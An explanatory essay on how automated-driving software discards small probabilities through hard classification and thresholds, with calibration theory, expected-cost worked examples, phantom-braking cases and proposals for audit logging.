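# Hard classifications, calibrated probabilities and low-probability collision risk in automated driving

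## From a neural network's scores to a car's decision

The software that drives an automated car has to infer from sensor data whether a shape at the roadside is a pedestrian and whether an oncoming car is about to turn. Neural networks, which learn to make such inferences from large numbers of examples, usually give a probability to every possible answer. The code around them often keeps only the most likely one, a step called hard classification. Suppose a network gives 97% to "the oncoming car goes straight on" and 3% to "it turns across our path". After hard classification, the car drives as though the turn could not happen. Whether a 3% chance justifies braking depends on how much harm a collision would do compared with braking unnecessarily, but the software can't make that comparison properly because it has discarded the probability of the turn.

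### What each part hands to the next

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as having four components: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to list objects with their types, positions and speeds. Prediction uses that list to produce possible future paths for each road user. Planning picks the car's path, and control turns it into steering and braking commands.

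Autoware, an open-source driving system, illustrates these handovers. In the Autoware Foundation's documented interface, each object comes with a probability that it exists, one or more possible types with a confidence level, and predicted paths. An older version of the planning input, also from the Autoware Foundation, allowed up to ten paths per object, each with its own confidence. The message definition for an object's type in ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, is *ObjectClassification*. It pairs one of twelve labels, such as car, pedestrian or animal, with a number between 0 and 1. The format can therefore express uncertainty, but the modules that send and receive the messages may not use it.

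Much of the industry has been moving away from separately built components. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift from rule-based pipelines to end-to-end networks, which use recordings of real vehicles to learn the whole process of turning sensor data into driving. Many of these systems still have distinct parts. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that they are end-to-end because training couples their parts around the final driving behaviour, not because they lack structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an encoder that produces objects and semantics alongside embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a scene without naming what is in it. In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) shows a downstream decoder whose outputs include driving actions and predictions for other road users. This design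 has an advantage because an embedding can preserve uncertainty that a label leaves out. But wherever engineers place a list of objects or paths between sensor and steering, they still have to decide which probabilities to include with it.

### Logits, softmax and argmax

A classifying network ends with one raw score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. In the form that Corbière (2022) gives in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis, the probability of class k out of K classes with logits z is

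$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an oncoming car could go straight on, turn across our path, or stop, and the network's logits for these three futures are 4.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 56.6. Dividing each by the sum gives 96.4%, 2.9% and 0.6%.

An exponential is always positive, so softmax never produces an exact zero. The 2.9% disappears only when a later line of code applies argmax, which returns only the class with the highest value. Argmax returns "straight on" here, and would do the same if "straight on" led by 51% to 49%.

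Deep networks in driving and robotics are overconfident, but the softmax layer is an unlikely cause, though people often blame it. Melotti, Premebida and colleagues, for example, attribute the overconfidence to "the nature of the SoftMax layer". But softmax can express any set of positive probabilities. If each logit is the logarithm of the desired probability, softmax returns exactly those probabilities. If a network gives 99.99% where 97% would be right, its logits are wrong, and we should look for the cause in whatever produced them.

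The usual training objective doesn't favor hard answers either, although the training labels are themselves hard (in each recorded case the car either turned or did not). Developers mostly train classifiers with cross-entropy, also called log loss, which penalizes each example by minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If 1,000 recorded situations look identical to the network and the oncoming car turned in 30 of them, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.135, when the network gives the turn its true frequency of 3%. The penalty rises to 0.171 at 10% and 0.208 at 0.1%. At zero it is infinite, because the car did turn in those 30 cases.

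Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if no other answer does equally well. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) treats cross-entropy as the standard example, which inherently pushes predictions towards the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that optimizing such a score is guaranteed to yield the true probabilities only if the search covers every possible predictor, whereas real training searches a limited family and stops at an approximate optimum.

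Their counterexample has one input, x. Half the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, from −1 to 1, the true probability of each class is 50%; outside the overlap, the class is certain. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, fits a single S-shaped curve, which cannot match these jumps. Even at the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, its probabilities are wrong. Large networks are much more flexible, and Błasiok and colleagues note that recent ones often give good probabilities where an earlier generation of image classifiers did not. The theory does not establish whether a given network's probabilities are right, so they have to be checked against data.

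### Calibration

A network's probabilities should be checked for calibration, which means that they match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which the network gives a 3% probability, about 3% should happen. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single case can never show this, because the event either occurs or does not. If a network gives each of ten events a 70% probability and seven of them occur, those probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

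Calibration alone does not make a warning useful. If 3% of oncoming cars at a junction turn across traffic, a program that outputs 3% for every car is calibrated but does not distinguish the cars that will turn from those that won't. A planner needs calibrated probabilities that are higher for dangerous cases than for harmless ones.

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean several things, and the difference matters a great deal for rare hazards. The most common test, confidence calibration, covers only the most likely class. Suppose a network gives 90% to "keeps its lane", 9% to "brakes" and 1% to "cuts in front of us", and in 100 such cases 90 vehicles keep their lane, 2 brake and 8 cut in. The network passes the test because its 90% was right, even though it understated the probability of the dangerous outcome by a factor of eight. Class-wise calibration checks each class separately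 and would catch the error. Multiclass calibration, also called canonical or full calibration, is stricter still and requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Lane observes that a lack of multiclass calibration could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action depends on less likely outcomes with severe consequences.

A calibration requirement should define its test, because papers use the same name for different tests. Lane uses "top-label" as another name for confidence calibration, whereas *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) uses it only for a stricter test that checks calibration separately for each predicted label.

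Full calibration is the natural requirement, but nobody can verify it for a realistic number of classes, such as the twelve on Autoware's list. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* calls it infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to test it grows exponentially with the number of classes.

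The practical fallback is class-wise calibration, which tests each hazard as its own yes-or-no question. It can miss some errors. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes a classifier that outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for some inputs and (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) for others. A class-wise test puts both kinds of input in one group because class 1 gets 0.4 in both. If that figure is too high for one kind and too low for the other, the errors can cancel.

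A probability can also be uncertain for different reasons. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Sun glare on a camera causes aleatoric uncertainty. If a network meets a rickshaw and its training data contained none, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more training data would reduce it. Corbière borrows a comparison from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from very little data.

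A single softmax output does not show which of these situations applies. Corbière reports that networks often give overconfident answers for inputs far from their training data, so a high score may hide a lack of relevant training. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also shift, since an extra sensor can resolve what looked like irreducible noise. The total uncertainty may be all that matters when deciding whether to brake or hand control back to a human.

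### Two ways to lose a small probability

A small probability can fail to reach the planner because the software discards it or because the network estimated it incorrectly. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence of both.

They describe the typical interface between perception and prediction as passing on only the most likely class and state of each object, even when the perception model has computed probabilities for all classes. Five years later, Shah and colleagues found that most trajectory predictors still ignored uncertainty from earlier stages.

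Ivanovic and colleagues examined driving data released by Lyft, at that time the only public driving dataset with class probabilities. They measured entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The average was 0.00 for cars and 0.01 for pedestrians, close to total certainty. Yet the most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of all tracked objects. Many of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one known class to another, including a nearby car that became a "pedestrian" in the middle of an intersection. An object does not change type as it moves, so if the probabilities were near-certain before and after such a switch, they were wrong at least once. Giving a planner all of these probabilities would have added very little to giving it only the most likely class.

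Classifiers can also be underconfident. Ivanovic and colleagues released a dataset from Tokyo in which the class probabilities have an average entropy of 1.10 for cars and 1.44 for pedestrians. The classifier that produced them picked the right class 96.8% of the time on a separate labelled set from the same region. A calibrated classifier with eleven classes and that accuracy could have an average entropy of roughly 0.3 at most, so these probabilities look underconfident. A planner that used them without correction would treat many ordinary cars as hazards.

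The two losses need different fixes, because passing more of the network's output to the next component does not correct an inaccurate probability, and recalibrating the network has no effect if the next step is an argmax, which keeps only the highest-scoring class and discards the probabilities.

### The intersection example

McAllister and colleagues illustrate the first kind of loss with an automated car approaching an intersection. An oncoming car is about to turn left across its path. The perception system detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane and that its indicator is flashing.

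In a system that passes on hard labels, the prediction module receives a description of a car in an ordinary lane with no indicator on. Nothing in that description suggests a turn, so the module predicts that the car will go straight on. That prediction leaves the road clear, so the planning module keeps the automated car moving, and the two cars collide when the other one turns.

In the alternative system, perception makes the same mistakes about lane and indicator, but it passes on the probabilities that the other car exists, that its indicator is on, and that it is in the turning lane. Prediction combines these into a probability that the car will obstruct the road ahead. Planning then avoids the crash by responding to the range of possible movements.

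The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose perception assigns a 5% probability to the car being in a turning lane. Half the cars in such a lane turn across traffic, and 0.5% of cars elsewhere do. The probability of a turn is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 3%. If perception passes on only "ordinary lane", the predicted probability of a turn can be at most 0.5%. If prediction also passes on only the most likely future, planning receives a turn probability of zero.

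McAllister and colleagues call the situation hypothetical and use it to make an argument. They built neither system and measured no crashes. The second car's safe outcome also assumes that perception gives a usable probability to the clues it missed. If perception had given the turning lane a probability of 0.01%, as an overconfident network might, the second car would have driven on like the first.

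*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* proposes that every component should accept probability distributions as input and produce them as output. The car must eventually make a hard decision, since it can hold only one steering angle at a time, but the paper places that decision at the end of the chain, not at the output of perception. To obtain the distributions, the paper recommends using Bayesian deep learning in all components. This treats a network's internal weights as uncertain, for instance by running the network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off and checking how much the outputs vary.

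How perception should pass its uncertain results to prediction was an open problem in 2017. Perception could send a set of samples, each a complete version of the scene, but that is slow for a system that must answer in real time. Prediction could instead build a map of where other road users may be, weighting each object by its probability of existing and spreading that weight over its possible positions. The paper reported no known work on scene prediction that took uncertain inputs.

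McAllister and colleagues also doubted a popular alternative, the ensemble, which uses the disagreement among several networks, usually trained separately, as a measure of uncertainty. A long chain of components has to combine uncertainties, and they wrote that those from ensembles cannot necessarily be combined in a meaningful way. Later work has weakened that objection. Corbière describes ensembles as a form of Bayesian averaging over models and reports that they represent uncertainty better than Bayesian neural networks do, while the switching-off method turned out to be a poor approximation. Two concerns remain. Approximation errors may build up from one component to the next, a worry McAllister and colleagues also raised about their own approach. Ensembles also require more computation, since five perception networks feeding five predictors make 25 combinations for every moment of driving.

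## How small a probability should change what the car does

Suppose the planner does receive the 3% probability that the oncoming car will turn across the automated car's path. To decide whether to slow down, the planner needs a rule for weighing that probability against the consequences of each possible mistake.

### The expected-cost rule

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For each action, the planner multiplies the cost of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

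$$\text{expected cost of action } a = \sum_k p_k \, C(a,k)$$

Here p_k is the probability of outcome k, and C(a,k) is the cost of taking action a when k happens. McAllister and colleagues recommend this approach, in the equivalent form of maximizing utility, for every part of a car's decision layer.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the rule to classifiers and points out that acting as if one class is true can be best even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The rule also applies when the losses are wasted time or the severity of an illness rather than money.

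With one hazard and one precaution, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let F be the extra cost of a false alarm, compared with correctly carrying on, and let M be the extra cost of a missed hazard, compared with correctly taking the precaution. If the hazard has probability p, the precaution is worth taking when pM is at least (1 − p)F, which means when p is at least

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

This is the break-even probability. It is 50% only if F and M are equal. If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1%.

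Ordinary software nevertheless uses a 50% threshold, because that is equivalent to choosing the likelier of two classes. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives 0.5 as the default for two-class problems, and its page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls that default "most likely not optimal". With more than two classes, argmax can discard even larger risks, such as when it returns "straight on" at 40% while two dangerous futures split the other 60% evenly.

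### The 3% turn worked through

The following probabilities and losses are illustrative. The oncoming car turns across our car's path with probability 0.03. If it turns and our car carries on, they collide with probability 0.2, because one of them will often stop or swerve in time. If our car slows gently instead, that probability falls to 0.01. If the oncoming car doesn't turn, there is no collision. A collision has a loss of 10,000 units, and slowing has a loss of 1 unit whether or not the oncoming car turns.

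- Carrying on has an expected cost of 0.03 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 60 units.
- Slowing has an expected cost of 1 + 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 4 units.

The expected loss from carrying on is fifteen times that from slowing, even though the other car will probably go straight on. If the planner receives only the label "going straight", it uses a turning probability of zero. It then calculates an expected loss of 0 for carrying on and 1 for slowing, so it carries on.

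To find the break-even probability, we replace 0.03 with an unknown q and set the two expected costs equal. Carrying on costs 2,000q and slowing costs 1 + 100q, which are equal when q = 1/1900, or about 0.05%. In general, if slowing costs c, a collision costs L, and the collision probabilities after a turn are r_go for carrying on and r_slow for slowing, then

$$q^* = \frac{c}{L\,(r_{\text{go}} - r_{\text{slow}})}$$

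The 3% in the example is 57 times the break-even value, so the car would still slow if a network understated the probability by a factor of 50.

| Change to the example | Cost of slowing | Cost of a collision | Collision probability if the other car turns and ours slows | Break-even turning probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Worse collision | 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.005% |
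| Slowing begins late and helps less | 1 | 10,000 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Slowing is more disruptive | 10 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Slowing is dangerous in itself | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 5.3% |
| Slowing is almost a tenth as bad as a collision | 950 | 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

A 50% cutoff would be right only in the last row. In the row above it, a 3% chance of a turn does not justify slowing, so the rule does not always make the car cautious.

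All of these costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticizes a published cost table for bank loans that assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake in driving would be to assign no cost to slowing whenever the other car did turn, because slowing was then correct, even though the passengers lose the same time either way. The mistake hardly matters when the cost of slowing is 1 unit, but in the last row it would move the break-even probability from 50% to 33%.

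A developer could try to keep hard labels and make the classifier more cautious, commonly by changing the mix of training examples. By Elkan's formula, lowering the threshold from 50% to 1/1900 this way would mean keeping only one in every 1,899 examples of cars that did not turn. Elkan instead recommends training on the data as they are and computing decisions from the resulting probabilities. This also suits driving because the break-even probability changes with speed, road surface and the distance to the vehicle behind. The planner has access to this information, but a classifier that labels the oncoming car lacks most of it.

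Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, compared a cost-based choice with argmax on ten kinds of traffic sign. They gave each possible misreading a cost in euros, based on estimates of fines and accident damage. Their program chose the label with the lowest risk, measured as the average cost in the worst tenth of cases, a more cautious measure than expected cost. When they added noise to the images or lowered the resolution, this method led to the correct driving action nearly 20% more often than argmax did. With very poor images, it usually chose a sign that called for driving slowly and cautiously. The test used altered still photographs and no driving, so it supports the method but does not establish how many crashes it would prevent.

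### Small risks met many times

A collision risk that looks negligible in one encounter can become large over many. If each encounter independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

Repetition does not change the break-even probability, because the losses from slowing add up too. Over 1,000 encounters like the one above, the expected loss is 60,000 units from carrying on and 4,000 from slowing. The risk that the rule accepts is easier to see across a fleet. At the break-even point, carrying on has a collision probability of 0.2/1900, or about 1 in 9,500, so a fleet that met 10,000 such situations a day and carried on each time would have roughly one collision a day.

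An operator might also want to avoid an unusually bad year, even if that raises the average cost somewhat. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) examines this tradeoff for weather warnings. In its example, a damaging event has a 1-in-30 chance of occurring each day for 30 days, and protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The average total loss is lowest when the warning system gives false alarms on 8% of harmless days, but minimizing the size of unusually large totals requires false alarms on 23% of them.

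Stephenson assumes independent events and notes that dependence between them generally makes total losses more variable. Independence is doubtful for a fleet whose cars all run the same software, since one error can recur in every car. This strengthens the case for more caution than the average loss alone would justify.

Very rare hazards create the opposite problem, because a detector can cause so many needless reactions that ignoring its warnings would cost less than heeding them. Stephenson derives how many times more likely a warning must be when the hazard is present than when it is absent for the warnings to be worth heeding. With the costs in the turning example, a hazard present in one encounter in a million requires a ratio of at least about 527.

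### Braking for nothing

One objection to a break-even probability of 0.05% is that a car in city traffic is always near something with at least that chance of doing something dangerous. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing collisions alone would result in "the vehicle never moving". Roboticists call a milder version of this the freezing robot problem. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this problem to underconfident risk estimates and cites several studies in which collisions were often much rarer than the planner's limit allowed.

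Needless braking can also injure people. NHTSA (2024), the US road-safety regulator, examined 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise robotaxis, with 1,194 vehicles affected. It found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Cruise recalled its software. The recall filing, also published by NHTSA, lists an erroneous response to "a perceived risk ahead" as one cause of unexpected braking, and rear-end collisions as a possible result.

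NHTSA also investigated Zoox, another robotaxi company, over sudden braking and recorded four crashes and three injuries in a fleet of 258 vehicles. According to Claims Journal (2025), Zoox said its software may have reacted "overcautiously" to a cyclist in or near a crosswalk just after the light turned green.

Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars have had similar problems. More than 840 Nissan Rogue drivers complained that automatic emergency braking activated with nothing ahead, and Claims Journal (2019) reported 14 crashes and five injuries linked to the issue. NHTSA (2026) counted 25,900 reported incidents of "phantom braking" among 695,000 Teslas but identified no collisions. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but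 said it was not ruling out a safety defect.

These cases show that false alarms do harm, and that the amount depends on how hard the car brakes and what is behind it. But the braking may not have come from heeding small probabilities. Many Tesla drivers reported it on sunny roads with shadows. If a network gives a shadow a 70% probability of being an obstacle, a car that treats anything above 50% as an obstacle will also brake for it, so hard classification does not prevent false alarms when the network is confidently wrong.

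The calculation should include the harm from false alarms, which the Cruise figures let us estimate roughly. Ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events is about one in 760. If each crash counts as 10,000 units of harm, that risk adds about 13 units to every hard stop. Together with the 1 unit for delay, this raises the break-even probability of a turn from 0.05% to about 0.7%, so a 3% chance would still justify braking. The estimate is crude because NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, and because a rear-end crash may do more or less harm than a collision with a turning car.

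Designers of emergency brakes often accept missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports such a trade-off for a backup braking system in trials with crossing traffic. The system produced 799 false alarms in 71,497 harmless trials (1.12%) and failed to brake in 24.2% of the 34,663 collisions that it could have avoided. It waits for several consecutive sensor scans before braking because the design relies on the main driving system to handle most crossings first.

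That false-alarm rate looks low partly because the trials contained only about two harmless crossings for each avoidable collision. On a road with 10,000 harmless crossings for every real conflict, the same rate would produce 112 needless emergency stops per conflict. An all-or-nothing emergency brake therefore needs a much higher probability threshold than a slight reduction in speed.

### Slowing gently and waiting for information

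Besides carrying on or braking hard, a car can ease off the accelerator, leave more space, or get ready to brake. Each response has different drawbacks, so each becomes worthwhile at a different probability of collision. A 0.1% risk may justify easing off but be far too small to justify an emergency stop.

Easing off also gives the car time to gather more information. Suppose our car lifts off for one second, at a loss of 0.1 units, and by then the other car's movement shows whether it is turning. If it is, our car brakes firmly, at a loss of 10 units, and the collision probability is still 0.01. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.03 × (10 + 100) = 3.4 units, slightly better than the 4 units for slowing at once. But if the delay raises the collision probability to 0.02, the expected loss becomes 6.4 units and slowing at once is better. Waiting is worthwhile only while the car keeps a good chance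 of avoiding a collision. In the 2018 Tempe crash, the software in Uber's test car held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, which used up time without preserving that chance.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review contingency planners in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. At an intersection, such a planner starts with a path that lets the car continue if the other car yields or stop if it turns, then chooses between the two once the other car's intention is clearer. Zheng and colleagues argue that the planner should keep both options open even when yielding or turning is unlikely, because the other car could still do either.

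They also suggest, as an illustration, that software could treat the other car's intention as settled once one outcome is more than 95% likely. With the costs used here, that would be far too early, because a remaining 5% chance of a turn is 95 times the break-even probability.

Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, used simulation to measure the benefit of planning for more than one outcome. Their car drove along a street with 20 pedestrians per kilometre, 5% of whom crossed. The planner prepared one trajectory for a clear road and another for a crossing pedestrian, and the two were identical for the first second. It weighted the cost of each trajectory by the probability of that situation, but always kept enough room to stop.

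The car averaged 10.7 m/s, while a worst-case planner, which prepared to stop for every pedestrian whose intention was uncertain, averaged 7.8 m/s. The penalty for acceleration and departures from the desired speed was 30.8 for the car and 65.9 for the worst-case planner. A car that knew in advance who would cross averaged 12.6 m/s, with a penalty of 15.5. When 25% of pedestrians crossed, the first car averaged 7.45 m/s and the worst-case planner 5.83 m/s, a smaller difference because stopping was necessary more often.

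Phiquepal and Toussaint also tested false alarms. Their simulated car met about 900 possible obstacles, and in one version 90% of these did not exist. Using the probability that each obstacle was real cut the penalty score for the car's driving from 0.95 to 0.56, and the car still avoided every real obstacle. Conditions in both experiments favoured the method, because the simulated perception supplied the probabilities and the uncertainty always cleared up as the car approached. The experiments still show that a car can account for small probabilities without stopping for every possible obstacle.

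### Who sets the costs

The calculation needs numbers for harm, delay and discomfort, and there is no agreed source for them. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, write that balancing safety, travel efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly to the vehicle's designer. Liu and colleagues call their table of euro costs "user-defined", and Zheng and colleagues call the acceptable probability of a safety failure "user-specified". McAllister and colleagues suggest that the user might adjust the balance between safety and the vehicle's other requirements. A passenger in a hurry would then be helping to decide how much risk pedestrians face.

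Researchers often simply pick weights. The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) uses 100 for collision, 10 for clearance from other vehicles, and 1 each for progress and comfort. If a collision counted as only 100 times as bad as slowing in the turning example, the break-even probability would be 5.3%, and the car would not slow at a probability of 3%. The comparison is loose because the planner's weights multiply quantities measured on different scales. Still, a weight chosen for convenience can have the same effect as discarding the probability.

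Whoever replaces costs with a fixed limit on collision probability is still deciding how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. In the example, carrying on has a 0.6% chance of ending in a collision, so the car may carry on if the limit is 1% but not if it is 0.1%.

Another dispute is over whose risk to count. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios with a planner that could minimize the risk to its own car, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Minimizing the average raised the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with minimizing only the car's risk. Minimizing only the risk to others worked worst overall because it greatly increased the risk to the car. The other road users in these simulations did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were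 about the car's movements.

The percentages do not determine what a fair exchange would be. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention an earlier planner whose designers claimed it distributed risk fairly by following four ethical principles. Critics replied that the designers had taken some of the principles out of context, and that the principles could conflict.

Regulators also influence the costs when they decide which failures require a recall. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise did not accept NHTSA's view that its hard braking needed a recall, but agreed to one to close the investigation. They disagreed even though both had the same braking data.

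Many decisions do not depend on settling these disputes. With a 3% chance of a turn, slowing is the better choice for anyone who thinks a collision is at least 176 times as bad as slowing gently. The exact values matter more near the break-even point. With a 0.1% chance of a turn, the car should carry on if a collision is 5,000 times as bad as slowing gently and slow down if it is 6,000 times as bad.

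## Where driving software throws small probabilities away

The planner can account for a 3% risk only if that estimate reaches it. A conventional driving system has at least six points between the detector and the planner where software can discard a small probability. Engineers added each one for a practical reason, usually to save computing time, reduce false alarms or simplify testing.

A log recorded after the software discards low-probability possibilities doesn't contain them, so an auditor needs the data from just before that step. The auditor can compare those data with a later record of what was actually on the road to measure how often the software discarded the right answer.

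| Cut | What the software drops | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | Detections with low scores | Every candidate box and its scores, before the threshold |
| Removal of overlapping boxes | All but the highest-scoring box in a cluster | Each deleted box and the box that displaced it |
| One-to-one matching | Every other way of linking detections to tracks | All matching costs, and the total for the second-best assignment |
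| Voting over time | Labels that lose the vote | Class probabilities for each frame |
| Top label | The probabilities of all other classes | The full list of class probabilities where prediction receives the object |
| Single trajectory | Less likely futures | Every predicted path with its probability, and the paths the planner used |

These logs need not be large. If a detector proposes 500 boxes ten times a second, and each box has five class scores and ten numbers for position and shape, the logs take up about 1 GB an hour at four bytes per number.

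### Score thresholds

A detector proposes many more boxes than there are objects. The model page for *lidar transfusion*, a lidar-only Autoware detector, lists 500 proposals and five classes: car, truck, bus, bicycle and pedestrian. Most proposals correspond to nothing, and each false one that is kept uses computing time and may cause needless braking. The software therefore ignores every object whose score is below a threshold, which is 0.2 by default in a published copy of its documentation.

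If the score were a calibrated probability, the break-even formula would make a cutoff of 0.2 right when missing an object is four times as bad as reacting to one that isn't there. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) notes that missing a vulnerable road user is worse than a false alarm, and its test counts both kinds of error at a cutoff of 0.3, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Both ratios are far below the 10,000 to 1 in the turning example.

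But the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Autoware's objects have a field called "existence_probability", and the documentation for another of its detectors, *lidar centerpoint*, states that this field holds the network's classification confidence, "not probability". A planner that multiplies this confidence by the harm a collision would cause may get a meaningless result.

The *lidar transfusion* settings also include a threshold for heading. The network expresses each object's heading as a vector, and the software ignores any car, truck, bus or bicycle whose vector is shorter than 0.3. A short vector suggests an uncertain heading, so the software can ignore a vehicle with a high score just because its heading is uncertain. The limit for pedestrians is zero, so this threshold does not exclude them.

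Hard detections also make a system easier to specify. *CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing a vehicle's sensors and software together, assumes that perception either detects an object or doesn't. It describes each combination of sensor and algorithm by its rates of missed objects and false alarms, and treats an object as detectable in given conditions if both rates are below a limit. The designer can then look for the cheapest set of sensors that covers every position the planner needs to check. With graded detections, the designer would also have to decide how the car should respond at each level of probability.

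Lowering the threshold recovers missing objects only if the detector gives them some score. *Toward Scalable, Flexible Scene Flow for Point Clouds* (2025) presents a method that estimates motion from tracked boxes. It uses a low threshold to miss as few objects as possible and relies on the tracker to reject false ones. The method worked much worse with the BEVFusion detector, which missed too many real objects even at low thresholds. Two detectors can have the same mean average precision, the usual benchmark score, and still differ greatly in how many real objects they miss at low thresholds.

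Melotti and colleagues found that softmax scores for pedestrians, cars and cyclists bunched near 0 and 1 in two driving datasets. Lowering such a network's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would recover few objects because few scores lie between those values.

An auditor counting the objects lost to a threshold also needs a definition of a miss. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor that checks for signs that a detector has overlooked something, labels a frame as an error if any road user up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side has no detection within 3 m. This label treats a completely missed pedestrian and a badly placed box alike. The label is also based only on detections scoring above 0.1, so an audit would need the weaker candidates too, to distinguish objects the network never proposed from those the software deleted.

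### Overlapping boxes

Detectors often put several boxes on one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much, so that one car isn't counted several times. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware bevfusion* documentation lists a default IoU limit of 0.1.

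That limit allows very little overlap. Suppose two cars are side by side, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. If errors in their estimated positions make their boxes overlap by 33 cm, the IoU exceeds 0.1 and the software deletes the lower-scoring car, even if its score is high. According to the *lidar transfusion* documentation, its IoU test applies only to cars by default, so the test does not delete one of two pedestrians walking close together.

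Suppression can also remove a second interpretation of the same object. If one box is labelled "cyclist" with a score of 0.45 and another "pedestrian" with 0.40, a version of suppression that compares boxes across classes keeps only the cyclist box. A log of deleted boxes makes both errors visible. If the tracker finds two objects a second later where the software had deleted a box, the deletion was probably wrong.

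### Matching detections to tracks

A tracker links detections over time so that the car can estimate an object's speed and direction. It calculates a cost for each pair of existing track and new detection, with a lower cost for a better fit. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. *NOVA* (2026), a tracker for driving, uses a neural network to estimate the probability p that a detection belongs to a track. It sets the cost to 1 − p and runs the same algorithm, which returns only the lowest-cost assignment.

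Suppose two pedestrians cross paths, and each new detection has a 55% probability of belonging to one track and 45% to the other. If the two matches are otherwise independent, the likelier pairing has a weight of 0.55 × 0.55 and the swapped pairing 0.45 × 0.45, which scale to probabilities of about 60% and 40%. The algorithm discards the swapped pairing. If the swap was correct, each pedestrian now has the other's history, and the estimated speeds and headings may be badly wrong.

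Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *MTP*, measured how tracking errors affect prediction. They gave a predictor two versions of the same objects' past movements, one from human annotations and one from a tracker. For 4,160 cases in the nuScenes driving dataset where the tracker had switched identities, the average error of the closest of ten predicted paths was 0.47 m with the annotations and 8.35 m with the tracker's output. The 50 minutes of test data contained about 200 identity switches or broken tracks within 5 m of the car, an average of one every 15 seconds. Newer trackers may make fewer such errors.

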